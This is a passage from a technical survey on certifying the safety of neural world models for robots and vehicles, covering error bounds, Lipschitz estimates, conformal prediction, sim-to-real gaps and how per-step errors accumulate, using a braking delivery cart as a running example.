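An engineer can apply the error bound by widening the network's predictions before building the abstraction. For the cell discussed earlier, the predicted distances ran from 3.06 to 3.22 m and the speeds from 1.08 to 1.21 m/s. Adding 0.02 on every side gives a rectangle that touches the same nine cells as before, so the widening adds no moves here. With an error bound of 0.1, the rectangle would touch 25 cells. When every cell has all the moves given by its widened predictions and the labels match, the abstraction is an over-approximation of the environment, and a "safe" verdict holds for the real cart. Errors that build up over many steps appear in the abstraction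 as extra moves.

These bounds apply only where there are samples. Elsewhere, the world model can hallucinate and make a safety filter that relies on it too optimistic, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) restricts a planner to a trusted domain made of balls around the training points, and uses the coverage bound to calculate how far the real system can stray from the plan. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, the bound was 0.134, and the worst deviation was about 0.01. None of 500 plans around obstacles led to a collision, while an ordinary planner that used the same network produced a plan that did.

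The training set had nine million points, which is fewer than four per axis in twelve dimensions. The error bound was small mainly because the estimated slope of the error was only about 0.2. The planner also needs at least as many controls as state variables, so that it can correct a deviation within one step. The delivery cart has two state variables and one control, its brake, so the error bound could apply to it but not the planner's guarantee.

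### Where a slope limit could come from

If M is estimated from the recordings as the steepest change of error between any two of them, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Suppose the samples are 4 cm apart along the corridor and the error is 0.01 at each of them, but a streak of oil halfway between two samples raises the error to 0.11. The error climbs by 0.10 over 2 cm, so M is at least 5 per metre. The estimate from the samples is 0, because the error is the same at all of them. An engineer who allowed a generous 0.5 would certify a bound of 0.02, less than a fifth of the true error. With M = 5, the formula gives the correct bound of 0.11.

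The earlier impossibility argument about the error also applies to M. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, in general, data can provide only a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant, not an upper bound, unless every input has been sampled. According to *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), estimating the constant also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function.

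Knuth and colleagues use a more careful estimate. They draw batches of random pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a probability distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. Their value for M is the fitted upper end plus a margin. In their experiments, this value was meant to exceed the true constant with probability 97.5 per cent. The planner needs three such constants, so the probability that all three values are large enough falls to about 93 per cent, and even this holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. They check the fit with a statistical test, which can reject a bad fit but cannot confirm a good one. The estimate could also miss the effect of the oil, because random pairs would rarely land on it.

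Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulations as sources for a Lipschitz constant. For the cart, physics can help us find M and also identify where no finite M exists. At the wall, the speed drops from 1 m/s to zero over no distance, so the domain has to end just before contact.

Physical knowledge may also bound the error directly, without M. If full braking always reduces the cart's speed by between 0.15 and 0.25 m/s in one step, a network that predicts a reduction of 0.2 m/s is wrong by at most 0.05 m/s. This bound requires no samples, but it holds only if the condition of the brakes and floor always keeps the reduction within that range.

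### Checking the network against known equations

When engineers have equations for the system, a solver can check the network against them over the whole domain. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) train a small network to imitate the equations, then use the solver to search for a state where the two differ by more than a chosen ε. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and repeat the process. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network with an added disturbance of up to ε includes every behaviour of the equations. The network itself serves as the abstraction, which a standard tool then checks for safety.

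No slope limit is necessary, because the solver works with the equations themselves. Abate and colleagues verified six systems in 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow*, an established tool, was faster on two of them but could not verify the other four, some of which have points where the slope is infinite. The systems were small, with at most three variables, and no network had more than 28 neurons.

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to larger systems. They replaced the equations in each small region with a linear approximation that has a proven error bound, and split the region when the approximation was too loose. With networks of three 64-neuron layers, they certified all ten of their test systems. The largest, a spacecraft model with seven variables, took 95 seconds. The older solver ran out of time on eight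 of the ten.

Another of their tests shows how little an average error reveals about the worst case. A network that predicts 50 steps of a simple system had a mean squared error of 0.002 on held-out data, but the verifier found 29 places where the prediction was off by more than 0.1. The verifier certified the network on 99.03 per cent of the domain, and an engineer could in principle confine the system to that part.

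Mathiesen and colleagues also certified, in 89 hours, that the outputs of a network with 67,000 parameters stay within 0.6 of those of a network with 4.2 million. This result belongs to the first step because both models are networks.

Equations are a model too, so this method assumes that the equations describe the environment accurately instead of assuming that the network does. Abate and colleagues allow the true system to deviate from the equations by up to δ, and then require the network to match the equations to within ε − δ. If the real cart obeys its braking equation to within δ, the bound ε covers the real cart. But the solver cannot determine δ, so it has to be established some other way. For most neural world models, engineers trained a network because they had no equations.

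### Kernel methods

*Gaussian process regression* predicts an unknown function from samples and also gives an uncertainty σ(z), which is small near the data and larger away from them. A *kernel*, a formula for how similar two inputs are, determines how the prediction spreads from one point to another. For samples without noise, a simple form of the error bound is

|true value − prediction| ≤ B · σ(z).

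B is an upper limit on the function's norm in a space of functions defined by the kernel. Roughly, the norm measures how large the function is and how much it oscillates. If σ is 0.004 at some point and B is 5, the error there is at most 0.02. If the true norm is 20, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.08. The formula also applies to a neural network if the unknown function is the network's error.

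B is even harder to know than M. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently cannot derive it from the knowledge they usually have. In their experiments, setting B too small led to safety violations. Setting it very large can also fail, because this widens the error bounds, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that an algorithm with very wide bounds may find nothing it can safely try and get stuck. Fiedler and colleagues also found that earlier implementations of a popular safe-tuning algorithm had replaced the factor in front of σ with a convenient constant, usually 2, which voids the theoretical guarantee.

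*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) tries to compute an upper bound on the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. The argument about recordings implies that any such guarantee must rest on a further assumption about the function.

*Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) applies a kernel bound to the robot with 24 distance readings from earlier, again compressing its 26-dimensional state into two coordinates. States with the same two coordinates can move to different places, so the next compressed state is a set instead of a point. In a small example from the paper, the encoder keeps only the sum x + y and the next sum is 1.1x, so the current sum doesn't determine the next one. The method adds a learned third input to represent the missing information, and the checker covers that input's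 whole range.

Building the first abstraction took about 11 minutes, and refining it took two hours. Reed and colleagues verified a large part of the compressed space for the task of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.

The result depends on a long list of assumptions:

- The robot's next state depends smoothly on its current state, with a known slope limit.
- The function has a norm of at most B.
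- The data contain the full state, without noise.
- The regions for "goal" and "obstacle" have the right shape after compression, which the method establishes by sampling, with a confidence of 99 per cent for each region.

Reed and colleagues state that B can be bounded from a Lipschitz constant. This is hard to reconcile with the doubts of Fiedler and colleagues. A Lipschitz constant alone also doesn't seem to be enough, since it limits only a function's slope, and a function with very fine, shallow ripples can have gentle slopes and a very large norm.

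They also acknowledge that the robot breaks the smoothness assumption. When a beam slides off the edge of an obstacle, the distance reading jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover the true function. They argue that their model encloses the jumps in a set of continuous functions, though this leaves a larger area unverified. Their argument is plausible, and the unverified regions do lie along the jumps, but the theorem as stated doesn't apply to the robot, which is its most impressive example.

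### Comparison with a detailed simulator

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure the error of a simple model against a high-fidelity simulator. The simulator can start from any state as often as needed, so they can sample a full grid. They train a second network, γ, whose output is at least as large as the error at every grid point, then add a constant to cover the gaps between points. The constant works like Mr in the coverage bound, with one term for the slope of the error and another for the slope of γ.

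In a test on a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, a controller designed on the simple model alone drove the robot into an obstacle. A controller designed on the model widened by the error bound drove the robot to its target. A test on a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator gave a similar result.

The bound for the robot is loose. Based on the published figures, γ is at most 0.11 m at the grid points and the constant adds about 0.20 m, for a total of about 0.31 m, which is about as far as the robot can drive in one step. Nearly all of the constant comes from the slope γ was allowed to have, so a flatter γ would tighten the bound.

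Two assumptions remain. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the slope of the error from data, so they could miss an equivalent of the oil streak even in a simulator. Their bound also applies to the difference between the simple model and Gazebo, not a real robot, and they leave real systems to future work. An engineer could use the method to compare a neural world model with a simulator, but would still need a bound on the simulator's own error.

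### Variables the network never sees

Suppose an engineer has a correct M for the cart and samples covering every distance, speed and braking command, but all the samples come from an empty cart. When the cart is fully loaded, its brakes slow it by only 1.2 m/s every second instead of 2. After one step of full braking, the network's prediction is off by 0.08 m/s, four times the certified bound of 0.02. From 1 m/s, the loaded cart needs about 42 cm to stop instead of 25.

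Load is a fourth input, and the samples cover only one value of it. The bound is therefore correct only at that load, which is a narrower claim than the engineer intended. The engineer can sample load too, or assume a limit on its effect and add that to the bound, but can do neither for a variable that nobody has thought of.

Some missing variables also change as the cart drives. Its brakes get hotter with every stop and may grip less, so the same distance, speed and command can lead to different results in the morning and after an hour of work. The error is then no longer a function of the network's inputs. Two recordings with identical inputs but different outcomes have an infinite slope between them, and Knuth and colleagues note that their estimate of M fails in this case. A network with a memory of recent stops might infer the temperature. Otherwise the engineer has to assume a range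 for the braking force and treat all variation within it as a disturbance.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a real robot arm to test the effect of missing information. In one task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With a world model trained on both colour and infrared images, the safety filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed in 85 per cent of trials, because colour images barely show temperature.

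In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour camera can show a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

A simple classifier on the colour images could tell whether the wax was overheating with 87 per cent accuracy, but mostly because safe images were more common. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, accuracy fell to 63 per cent. Kim and colleagues propose a better measure, which estimates how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. It came to 22 per cent for colour and 80 per cent for infrared. For the rice, the colour images scored 96 per cent because the measure tests whether a spill is already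 visible. Assessing whether a spill can be predicted requires a separate test of predictions over several steps.

These tests worked because Kim and colleagues already knew that temperature mattered and had a camera that could measure it. They also found that training with the extra sensor made the robot safer, though more cautious, even when it later ran on colour images alone.

### Labels that are wrong about the world

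Even a network that always predicts the sensor reading exactly can support a false claim of safety. Suppose the cart's distance sensor sits 15 cm behind its front bumper, and the abstraction labels every cell with a distance above zero "no collision". When the sensor reads 12 cm, the bumper has already hit the wall. The network predicted 12 cm, so its error is zero. The fault is in the state mapping between the network and the world.

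The third condition for simulation, that matching states have the same labels, therefore needs its own evidence in the second step. The engineer can easily correct a known offset by moving the label's boundary to 15 cm. To find an unknown offset, the engineer needs a record of collisions that doesn't depend on the distance sensor, such as one from a contact switch on the bumper. A glass door that the sensor doesn't detect or a load that sticks out in front would cause the same problem.

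The mapping is harder to inspect when the network's state is a learned code, or *latent*, computed from camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that an encoder can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent. A filter whose only inputs are the latent and the proposed action then treats both states alike, so it is wrong about one of them. A proof about the latent applies to the real system only with two safety margins, one for the error of the predicted latents and one for how much less safe a real state can be than the state that represents its latent. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which engineers usually don't have.

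Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions from recordings into cells and calculate the *overlap*, the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 120 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 12 per cent of safe actions to avoid every recorded danger. In a simulated navigation task, they compared three ways of using safety labels in training, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels had the lowest overlap. A low overlap is evidence only about the recordings, because a cell that looks safe may contain an unrecorded danger.

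A better encoder can recover only what the observation contains. If the camera image shows the glass door but the encoder discards that information, more training may get the encoder to keep it. If the image contains no trace of the door, the cart needs another sensor.

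## Evidence from sampled real behaviour, and what happens when the policy changes

Bounding how *often* the network's error is large takes weaker assumptions than bounding how large it can get. An engineer can run the policy on the real cart many times, measure how wrong the network was on each run, and use *conformal prediction*, the standard method, to work out how wrong it is likely to be on the next run.

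### Conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the engineer wants a bound that covers 95 per cent of future runs. After training ends, the engineer records n = 99 new runs of 100 steps each, with starts drawn at random in the same way as in later use. These are the *calibration runs*. The procedure is:

1. For each run, start the network from the cart's actual position and speed, and let it predict all 100 steps under the same policy.
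2. Record the largest gap between the predicted and the actual distance at any step. This is the run's *score*.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at place (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Here that is the 95th.
4. Widen every predicted distance by that score on both sides.

If the 95th score is 8 cm, a new run stays within 8 cm of its prediction at all 100 steps with probability at least 95 per cent. The new run comes from the same distribution as the other 99, so when all 100 scores are sorted, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. Its score is at most 8 cm whenever it is in one of the lowest 95 places. This argument holds for any network, although a bad network gives a large score.

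The engineer can apply this result by labelling every cell that comes within 8 cm of the wall "collision". If a sound abstraction never enters such a cell, and we ignore the Gaussian spread, the network's predicted runs stay more than 8 cm from the wall, so the real cart collides in at most 5 per cent of runs.

That guarantee is weak when an error could cause a collision, and 99 runs can't support a much stronger one. Even a bound set at the largest score covers only 99 per cent of future runs, and 99.9 per cent coverage takes at least 999 calibration runs. The method also doesn't limit the error in runs that fall outside the bound, where the network could be wrong by several metres.

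The proof requires the 100 runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. The steps within one run don't, because an error at one step tends to persist at the next, so each run gets a single score. Runs recorded over a month of brake wear don't meet it either, because the new run always has the most worn brakes and its score is therefore more likely to be near the top.

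The 95 per cent is also an average over calibration sets. If many engineers each recorded 99 runs and computed their own bound, the bounds would cover 95 per cent of future runs on average, but about one engineer in twenty would get a bound that covers less than 91 per cent and could not tell. An engineer who wants a separate confidence figure can use the 98th score instead of the 95th. With 96 per cent confidence, that bound covers at least 95 per cent of future runs.

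The figure also doesn't apply to each start separately. If 4 per cent of runs begin at a dock with a slippery floor, a 95 per cent bound can fail on all of those runs and still hold overall.

### Bounds that vary with the state

When the network is much less accurate in some places than in others, a single bound for the whole domain is looser than necessary where the network is accurate. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) let the bound depend on the state in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. In their systems, the controller and the equations of motion are known, and the unknown is the error of a perception network that estimates position from sensor data. They record runs under the controller they want to verify and divide the state space into boxes. Each run's score for a box is the largest perception error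 while the system was in that box.

The seven boxes share the 5 per cent allowance for failure equally. Each box's bound may fail in at most 0.71 per cent of runs, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 5 per cent. A verifier then computes every state the system can reach when each error lies anywhere within its box's bound. If the bounds hold throughout a run, the system stays within those states.

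The method was tested on the mountain car, with simulated and deliberately blurred camera images, and on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner using 21 laser distance readings. Each test used 4,000 runs, half of them reserved for checking coverage. The comparison method lets the bound vary with time instead of state. For each method, the table gives the version with the smallest reachable sets.

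| System | Bound varies with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | state (7 boxes) | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car | time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | state (9 boxes) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The two figures below 95 per cent are consistent with the theorem, because coverage varies between calibration sets and 2,000 test runs measure it only to within about one percentage point.

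For the mountain car, the sets shrank by a fifth but took five times as long to compute. With only two boxes, they were much larger than those of the time-based method. For the racing car, the total hardly changed, but the result improved near the corner, where perception errors are concentrated, and the verified distance from the walls rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. This guarantee assumes that the equations of motion, which rule out tyre slip, are exact, so only the perception part of the second step has statistical support.

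### Learned dynamics

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do not use known equations in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a network to predict the next state and score whole runs, as in the cart example. They use 1,000 calibration runs to compute a bound with 90 per cent coverage. They then draw 2,000 new starts and check whether the prediction from each one, widened by this bound, avoids every unsafe state.

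In the cart-pole test, the paper's policy had useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while the policies from five other training methods had none beyond 20. In the drone tests, two of the other methods also had long guarantees, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place. All these tests used a simulator as the "unknown environment".

Their formula for the probability of a safe run multiplies three numbers: the share of starts that pass (minus an allowance for sampling error), the coverage of 0.90, and the confidence of 0.95. If all 2,000 starts pass, the allowance is 0.03 and the result is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.83. Multiplying by the confidence treats it as a probability of safety, which is the mistake described earlier.

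An unsafe run must either begin at a start that fails the check or leave the widened prediction. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 3 per cent of starts fail, and on average over calibration sets at most 10 per cent of runs leave the prediction. Subtracting both from 100 per cent leaves the policy safe in at least 87 per cent of runs. The published formula gives a smaller figure than subtraction when every start passes, but when only half do it gives 0.40 instead of 0.37, which is too high. Multiplying by 0.90 would require 90 per cent coverage from each individual start, which conformal prediction doesn't provide.

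### Calibrating in a simulator

Real runs are expensive, so engineers often use simulated ones. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) trains a neural network on a simulator's runs to predict which states the system can reach. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes how to widen such predictions with robust conformal inference, which allows for a difference in distribution between simulated and real runs.

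As a simple case, suppose that the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the simulator and reality. A bound that covers 98 per cent of simulated runs then covers at least 95 per cent of real ones, so with 99 simulated runs the engineer uses the 98th score instead of the 95th. But the engineer can't confirm the 3-point limit from simulated runs. If the true difference could exceed 5 points, this adjustment can't guarantee 95 per cent coverage, whichever score the engineer uses.

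In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor in simulation. Each controller had to pass a series of random simulated runs without failure. By the zero-failure bound, this gives 99 per cent confidence that violations occur in at most 1 per cent of such runs. The final controllers worked on the real machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them.

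Other controllers with certificates did worse. One that had been proved stable for a simplified linear model failed on the real quadrotor in the wind. Controllers from the first stage of training had also passed the statistical test, but over a smaller range of starting states. One of them could not balance the pole, and neither of the two quadrotor controllers finished its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. But the final controllers had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region's size.

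### Comparing the guarantee with the modelled system

Few studies run the abstraction, the network and the modelled system side by side, but ten Voorde's 2024 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, does. The system is a cart on a rail that balances a pendulum, simulated from known equations. The cart must bring the pendulum to rest within 20 steps without running off the end of the rail. The abstraction, built with the method of Adams and colleagues, has 25,600 cells and gives a range for each probability of moving between them.

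The thesis also estimates the true success rates of the network and the system in 256 of these cells, where the cart and pendulum start almost at rest, by running both from 2,048 random starts per cell. The two rates were nearly the same in every cell, and in many cells both were 100 per cent, so the network was a good model of the system, at least in the 1 per cent of cells compared. Yet the abstraction did not certify a success probability of 95 per cent for any cell, because the first step's bounds on the network's predicted position and angle were too loose. The taxi network had the opposite problem, because its internal map was good but the safety conclusion was wrong.

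The abstraction also worked poorly for finding a policy. When ten Voorde used it to choose between three control modes, the resulting policy switched erratically, and none of the runs shown reached the goal in either the network or the system.

The thesis allows for the network's error by adding Gaussian noise, with a spread estimated from the errors on test data. If the errors are Gaussian, 99.7 per cent of single-step errors lie within three standard deviations. If errors at different steps were also independent, about 6 per cent of 20-step runs would go outside that range at least once. Scoring whole runs, as in conformal prediction, avoids assuming that errors are Gaussian or independent between steps.

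### When a simulator's verdict counts as evidence

Developers have begun to test driving policies inside world models that generate video of the road ahead. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for deciding when the results of such tests are admissible as safety evidence. The standard has five levels, and a world model must pass them in order.

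| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic. |
| L1 | Different commands lead to correspondingly different outcomes. |
| L2 | Within declared conditions and a declared time limit, the simulated world reacts as the real one does. The simulator detects and refuses anything outside those conditions. |
| L3 | Failures of the simulator can be told apart from failures of the policy. |
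| L4 | Within the declared conditions, simulated results correlate with measured real ones. |

Only results from a simulator at L4 count as assurance evidence. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, at the lower levels, using 400 clips. Vista's video was closer to real footage on the standard measure (a distance of 151, against 159 for Epona), but Vista carried out 33 per cent of the commanded manoeuvres and Epona 54 per cent. Vista's average position error stayed below half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Realistic video is therefore poor evidence that a model responds correctly to a policy's actions.

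To pass L1, a model only has to follow commands significantly more often than chance, which is one in eight here. Vista passed, although its car finished within three metres of the commanded endpoint in only 8 per cent of clips. The paper does not yet apply L3 or L4 to either model, and it acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

Even L4 doesn't bound the real failure rate. If a simulator predicts exactly half of the real crash rate for each of ten policies, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is too low. A simulator at L4 is empirically faithful, but any limit on the real crash rate would still have to come from a statistical bound based on real runs.

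### Why planners find the model's mistakes

A driving model learns mostly from what human drivers did, so little data supports its predictions about actions those drivers rarely took. A new policy may take those actions often.

The problem is worse when a planner chooses the policy by searching the model, because the search favours plans whose predicted outcomes are too good. Suppose the planner compares many plans, 300 of them unsafe, and each unsafe plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of being predicted to be safe and faster than every safe plan. The network's predictions are correct for 99 per cent of the unsafe plans, but the probability of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and the planner then picks an unsafe plan. Model checking the plan on the network doesn't reveal the error, because the plan is safe in the network.

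*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example in which the policy that collects the data almost never enters one region, so the model's mistakes there barely affect the training loss. The model predicts a reward of 20 for a state in that region whose true reward is negative. The best policy in the model then goes there every time.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the recorded trips in the earlier warehouse example use the shortcut. The network predicts these trips wrongly, because it leaves out the forklifts, and predicts all other trips correctly. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the average error in the data is 0.001. Under a policy that always takes the shortcut, the network predicts every trip wrongly, so the average error is 1.

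The general rule compares how common each kind of trip is under the two policies. Let μ(z) be the share of trips of kind z in the data, ν(z) their share under the new policy, and e(z) the network's error on them. If ν(z) ≤ C · μ(z) for every z, then

Σ ν(z) e(z) ≤ C · Σ μ(z) e(z).

C is the largest *density ratio*. For the policy that always takes the shortcut, C = 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals its actual error. A policy that takes the shortcut on 2 per cent of trips has C = 20 and an average error of at most 0.02. If the data contain no trips through the shortcut, C is infinite and the rule gives no bound.

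The ratio also grows quickly with the number of choices in a run. In the ten-junction example, a policy that always turns left takes the all-left route 1,024 times as often as one that turns at random.

Conformal bounds weaken by the same factor. If a bound fails in 5 per cent of runs under the old policy, the rule limits failures under the new one to 1,000 × 5 per cent, which is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent. Keeping the limit at 5 per cent under the new policy requires a bound that fails in at most 0.005 per cent of the old policy's runs, which takes 19,999 calibration runs. Recording 99 runs under the new policy gives 95 per cent coverage directly.

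### Small changes and fresh data

Changing the policy gradually is one way to keep the ratio small. Delgrange and colleagues limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action in any state. Their theorem multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. It bounds the gap between the total discounted reward in the world model and in the environment, using only average errors on data from the old policy.

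The theorem holds only if no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an action's probability can rise by about 1 per cent, and a rise of half a per cent already doubles the bound. The practical algorithm discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them. On 57 Atari games it outscored the standard method PPO, and it learned more accurate transitions than a related method without the restriction. These results are about rewards in games and don't test a safety guarantee.

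The more direct remedy is to collect data under the policy that needs the certificate. Ma and colleagues gather new runs with the latest policy in every round of training. For the final certificate, the engineer has to freeze the policy, record fresh calibration runs with it, compute the bound and repeat the model check. If the check fails and the engineer changes the policy, the old runs can be used for training, but the new policy needs its own calibration runs. For this reason, Curcio and colleagues restart their statistical test after every repair. With repeated tests, the engineer should divide the allowed 1 per cent among the rounds, as in the extraction of automata.

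These runs take place before the policy has a certificate, and on the shortcut that means driving among forklifts. An operator with a stop button makes this safer, but nobody knows how a stopped run would have ended, so the engineer has to count it as a failure. Driving at half speed is also safer, but it is a different policy, so its runs don't support a certificate for full speed.

The verifier can withhold approval until enough runs exist. Delgrange observes that current estimates of abstraction error often assume a fixed data distribution, which no longer holds as the policy changes, and proposes updating these estimates as the agent collects data. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified, whatever reward the world model predicts there.

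## How errors add up across steps and over time

The argument about the cart started from a collision probability of 0.001 in the abstraction, but didn't give the probability in the network or in the real corridor. To find them, an engineer has to add the errors of the first and second steps, then accumulate the total over the 100 transitions of a run.

### Adding the two steps

When both steps are sound, there are no errors to add up. Simulation is transitive, as explained earlier, so a "no collision" verdict holds for the real cart, on the domain and under the assumptions of both proofs.

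Distances add by the triangle inequality. If the abstraction's position is always within 2 cm of the network's, and the network's is within 3 cm of the cart's, then the abstraction's position is within 5 cm of the cart's. Probabilities of disagreement add too. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) defines a match in which matching states may be up to ε apart and each transition may break the match with probability up to δ. It proves that along a chain of three models, the two values of ε add up, and so do the two values of δ.

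Small differences between states can add up, so "close" can't be treated as "equal". *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a row of states in which each state's probability of making a certain move is 1/n higher than its neighbour's. Every state closely matches the next, but the first never makes the move and the last always does. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) shows that one published definition of closeness doesn't account for this accumulation. However small the tolerance, the definition can accept two states as close even though one is certain to reach a given label within two steps and the other can't reach it at all.

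Combining steps also means adding the probabilities that their samples are misleading. Suppose the first step rests on the 30,000 clean runs from earlier, which limit the rate of disagreement to 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. The second step rests on 99 calibration runs and their 98th score, which covers at least 95 per cent of future runs with 96 per cent confidence. The first sample is misleading with probability at most 5 per cent, and the second with probability at most 4 per cent. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of them is misleading is at most 9 per cent, whether or not the samples are independent.

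The limits on failure add up to 5.01 per cent and must be kept separate from the confidence. If the abstraction never comes within the calibrated distance of the wall, we can be at least 91 per cent confident that the real cart collides in at most 5.01 per cent of runs. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence overall can raise the first step's confidence to 99 per cent, which takes about 46,000 clean runs.

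### What the nine combinations yield

In the table below, the checker has shown that the abstraction never collides, with whatever margin the second step requires. ε₁ and ε₂ are upper limits on how often whole runs disagree in each step, and 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂ are the corresponding confidences.

| First step | Second step sound, given an assumption about the environment | Second step probabilistic | Second step empirical |
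|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The cart never collides if the assumption holds. | The cart collides with probability at most ε₂, with confidence 1 − δ₂. | The network never collides. For the cart there are only test results. |
| Probabilistic | The cart collides with probability at most ε₁, with confidence 1 − δ₁, if the assumption holds and runs can be paired. | The cart collides with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂, with confidence 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. | The network collides with probability at most ε₁, with confidence 1 − δ₁. For the cart there are only test results. |
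| Empirical | Every failure of the cart is also in the network, but the abstraction may lack it. | A theorem links the cart to the network, but none links the network to the verdict. | Neither link has a theorem. |

All the probabilities apply to the sampled distribution of starts and to the policy that produced the data.

The limit ε₁ carries over to the cart only if the second step links individual runs of the network and the cart. A sound second step may establish only that the network *allows* everything the cart can do. Suppose the network gives a skid a probability of one in a million, but the real cart skids in one run in ten. The second step is still sound, because the network includes the skid. But if the abstraction leaves the skid out, it disagrees with the network in one run in a million and with the cart in one run in ten. A proof could link the runs by showing that, from every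 start, the cart stays within a fixed distance of a network that makes a single prediction.

A sound first step only removes ε₁ and δ₁ from the sums; it doesn't improve the grade of the second step. If someone ices the corridor floor overnight, the proof about the network is still valid in the morning, but the cart slides into the wall. Because the proof is valid whether or not the floor is icy, it can't be evidence about the floor's condition.

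### Disagreements over a whole run

Error bounds on whole runs, such as those based on conformal scores, already include the errors that build up over time, but bounds on single transitions don't. The standard notion for single transitions is *ε-bisimulation*, which Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced. Two states match if they have the same labels and if, for any set of next states, the probability that either state moves into the set is at most ε higher than the probability that the other moves into states matching those in the set. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua, 2011) gives a version for probabilistic automata, which can leave some choices open.

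Suppose two models start in matching states. The definition makes it possible to pair their moves so that after one transition they are in matching states again with probability at least 1 − ε. If they are, the same holds for the next transition. They therefore stay matched for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. As long as they match, they have the same labels, so one can collide without the other only after the match breaks. The two collision probabilities thus differ by at most

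1 − (1 − ε)^T,

which is never more than Tε. Bian and Abate prove this for every property with a time limit of T steps, and for continuous states as well as finite ones.

Now the two open numbers for the cart can be filled in. Suppose the per-step error is at most 0.00001 between abstraction and network and at most 0.0001 between network and environment. The second figure has to come from real driving or from assumptions about the corridor. Over 100 steps:

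- in the abstraction, the collision probability is at most 0.001;
- in the network, it is at most 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002;
- in the real corridor, it is at most 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.012.

If the operator requires at most 1 per cent, this argument fails to establish it, although the checker's own figure was ten times better than required. Replacing the first step with a perfect one doesn't help enough, because the second step's error alone still gives 0.011. To meet the requirement, the disagreements can use up at most 0.009, so the total per-step error must satisfy

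ε ≤ 1 − 0.991^(1/100) ≈ 0.00009.

If the first step's error stays the same, the second step's error has to fall from 0.0001 to 0.00008. Alternatively, the operator could keep both errors as they are and claim the 1 per cent limit only for runs of up to 82 steps, which the same calculation supports.

These figures assume that the per-step limits hold in every state the cart can reach. An engineer often knows only the *average* error over the states that real runs visit. The bound Tε still holds with that average, but 1 − (1 − ε)^T may not. For example, if two models agree for 99 steps and always disagree on the hundredth, the average error is 0.01. Tε correctly gives 1, but 1 − (1 − ε)^T gives 0.63, which is too low.

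### When the bound is tight

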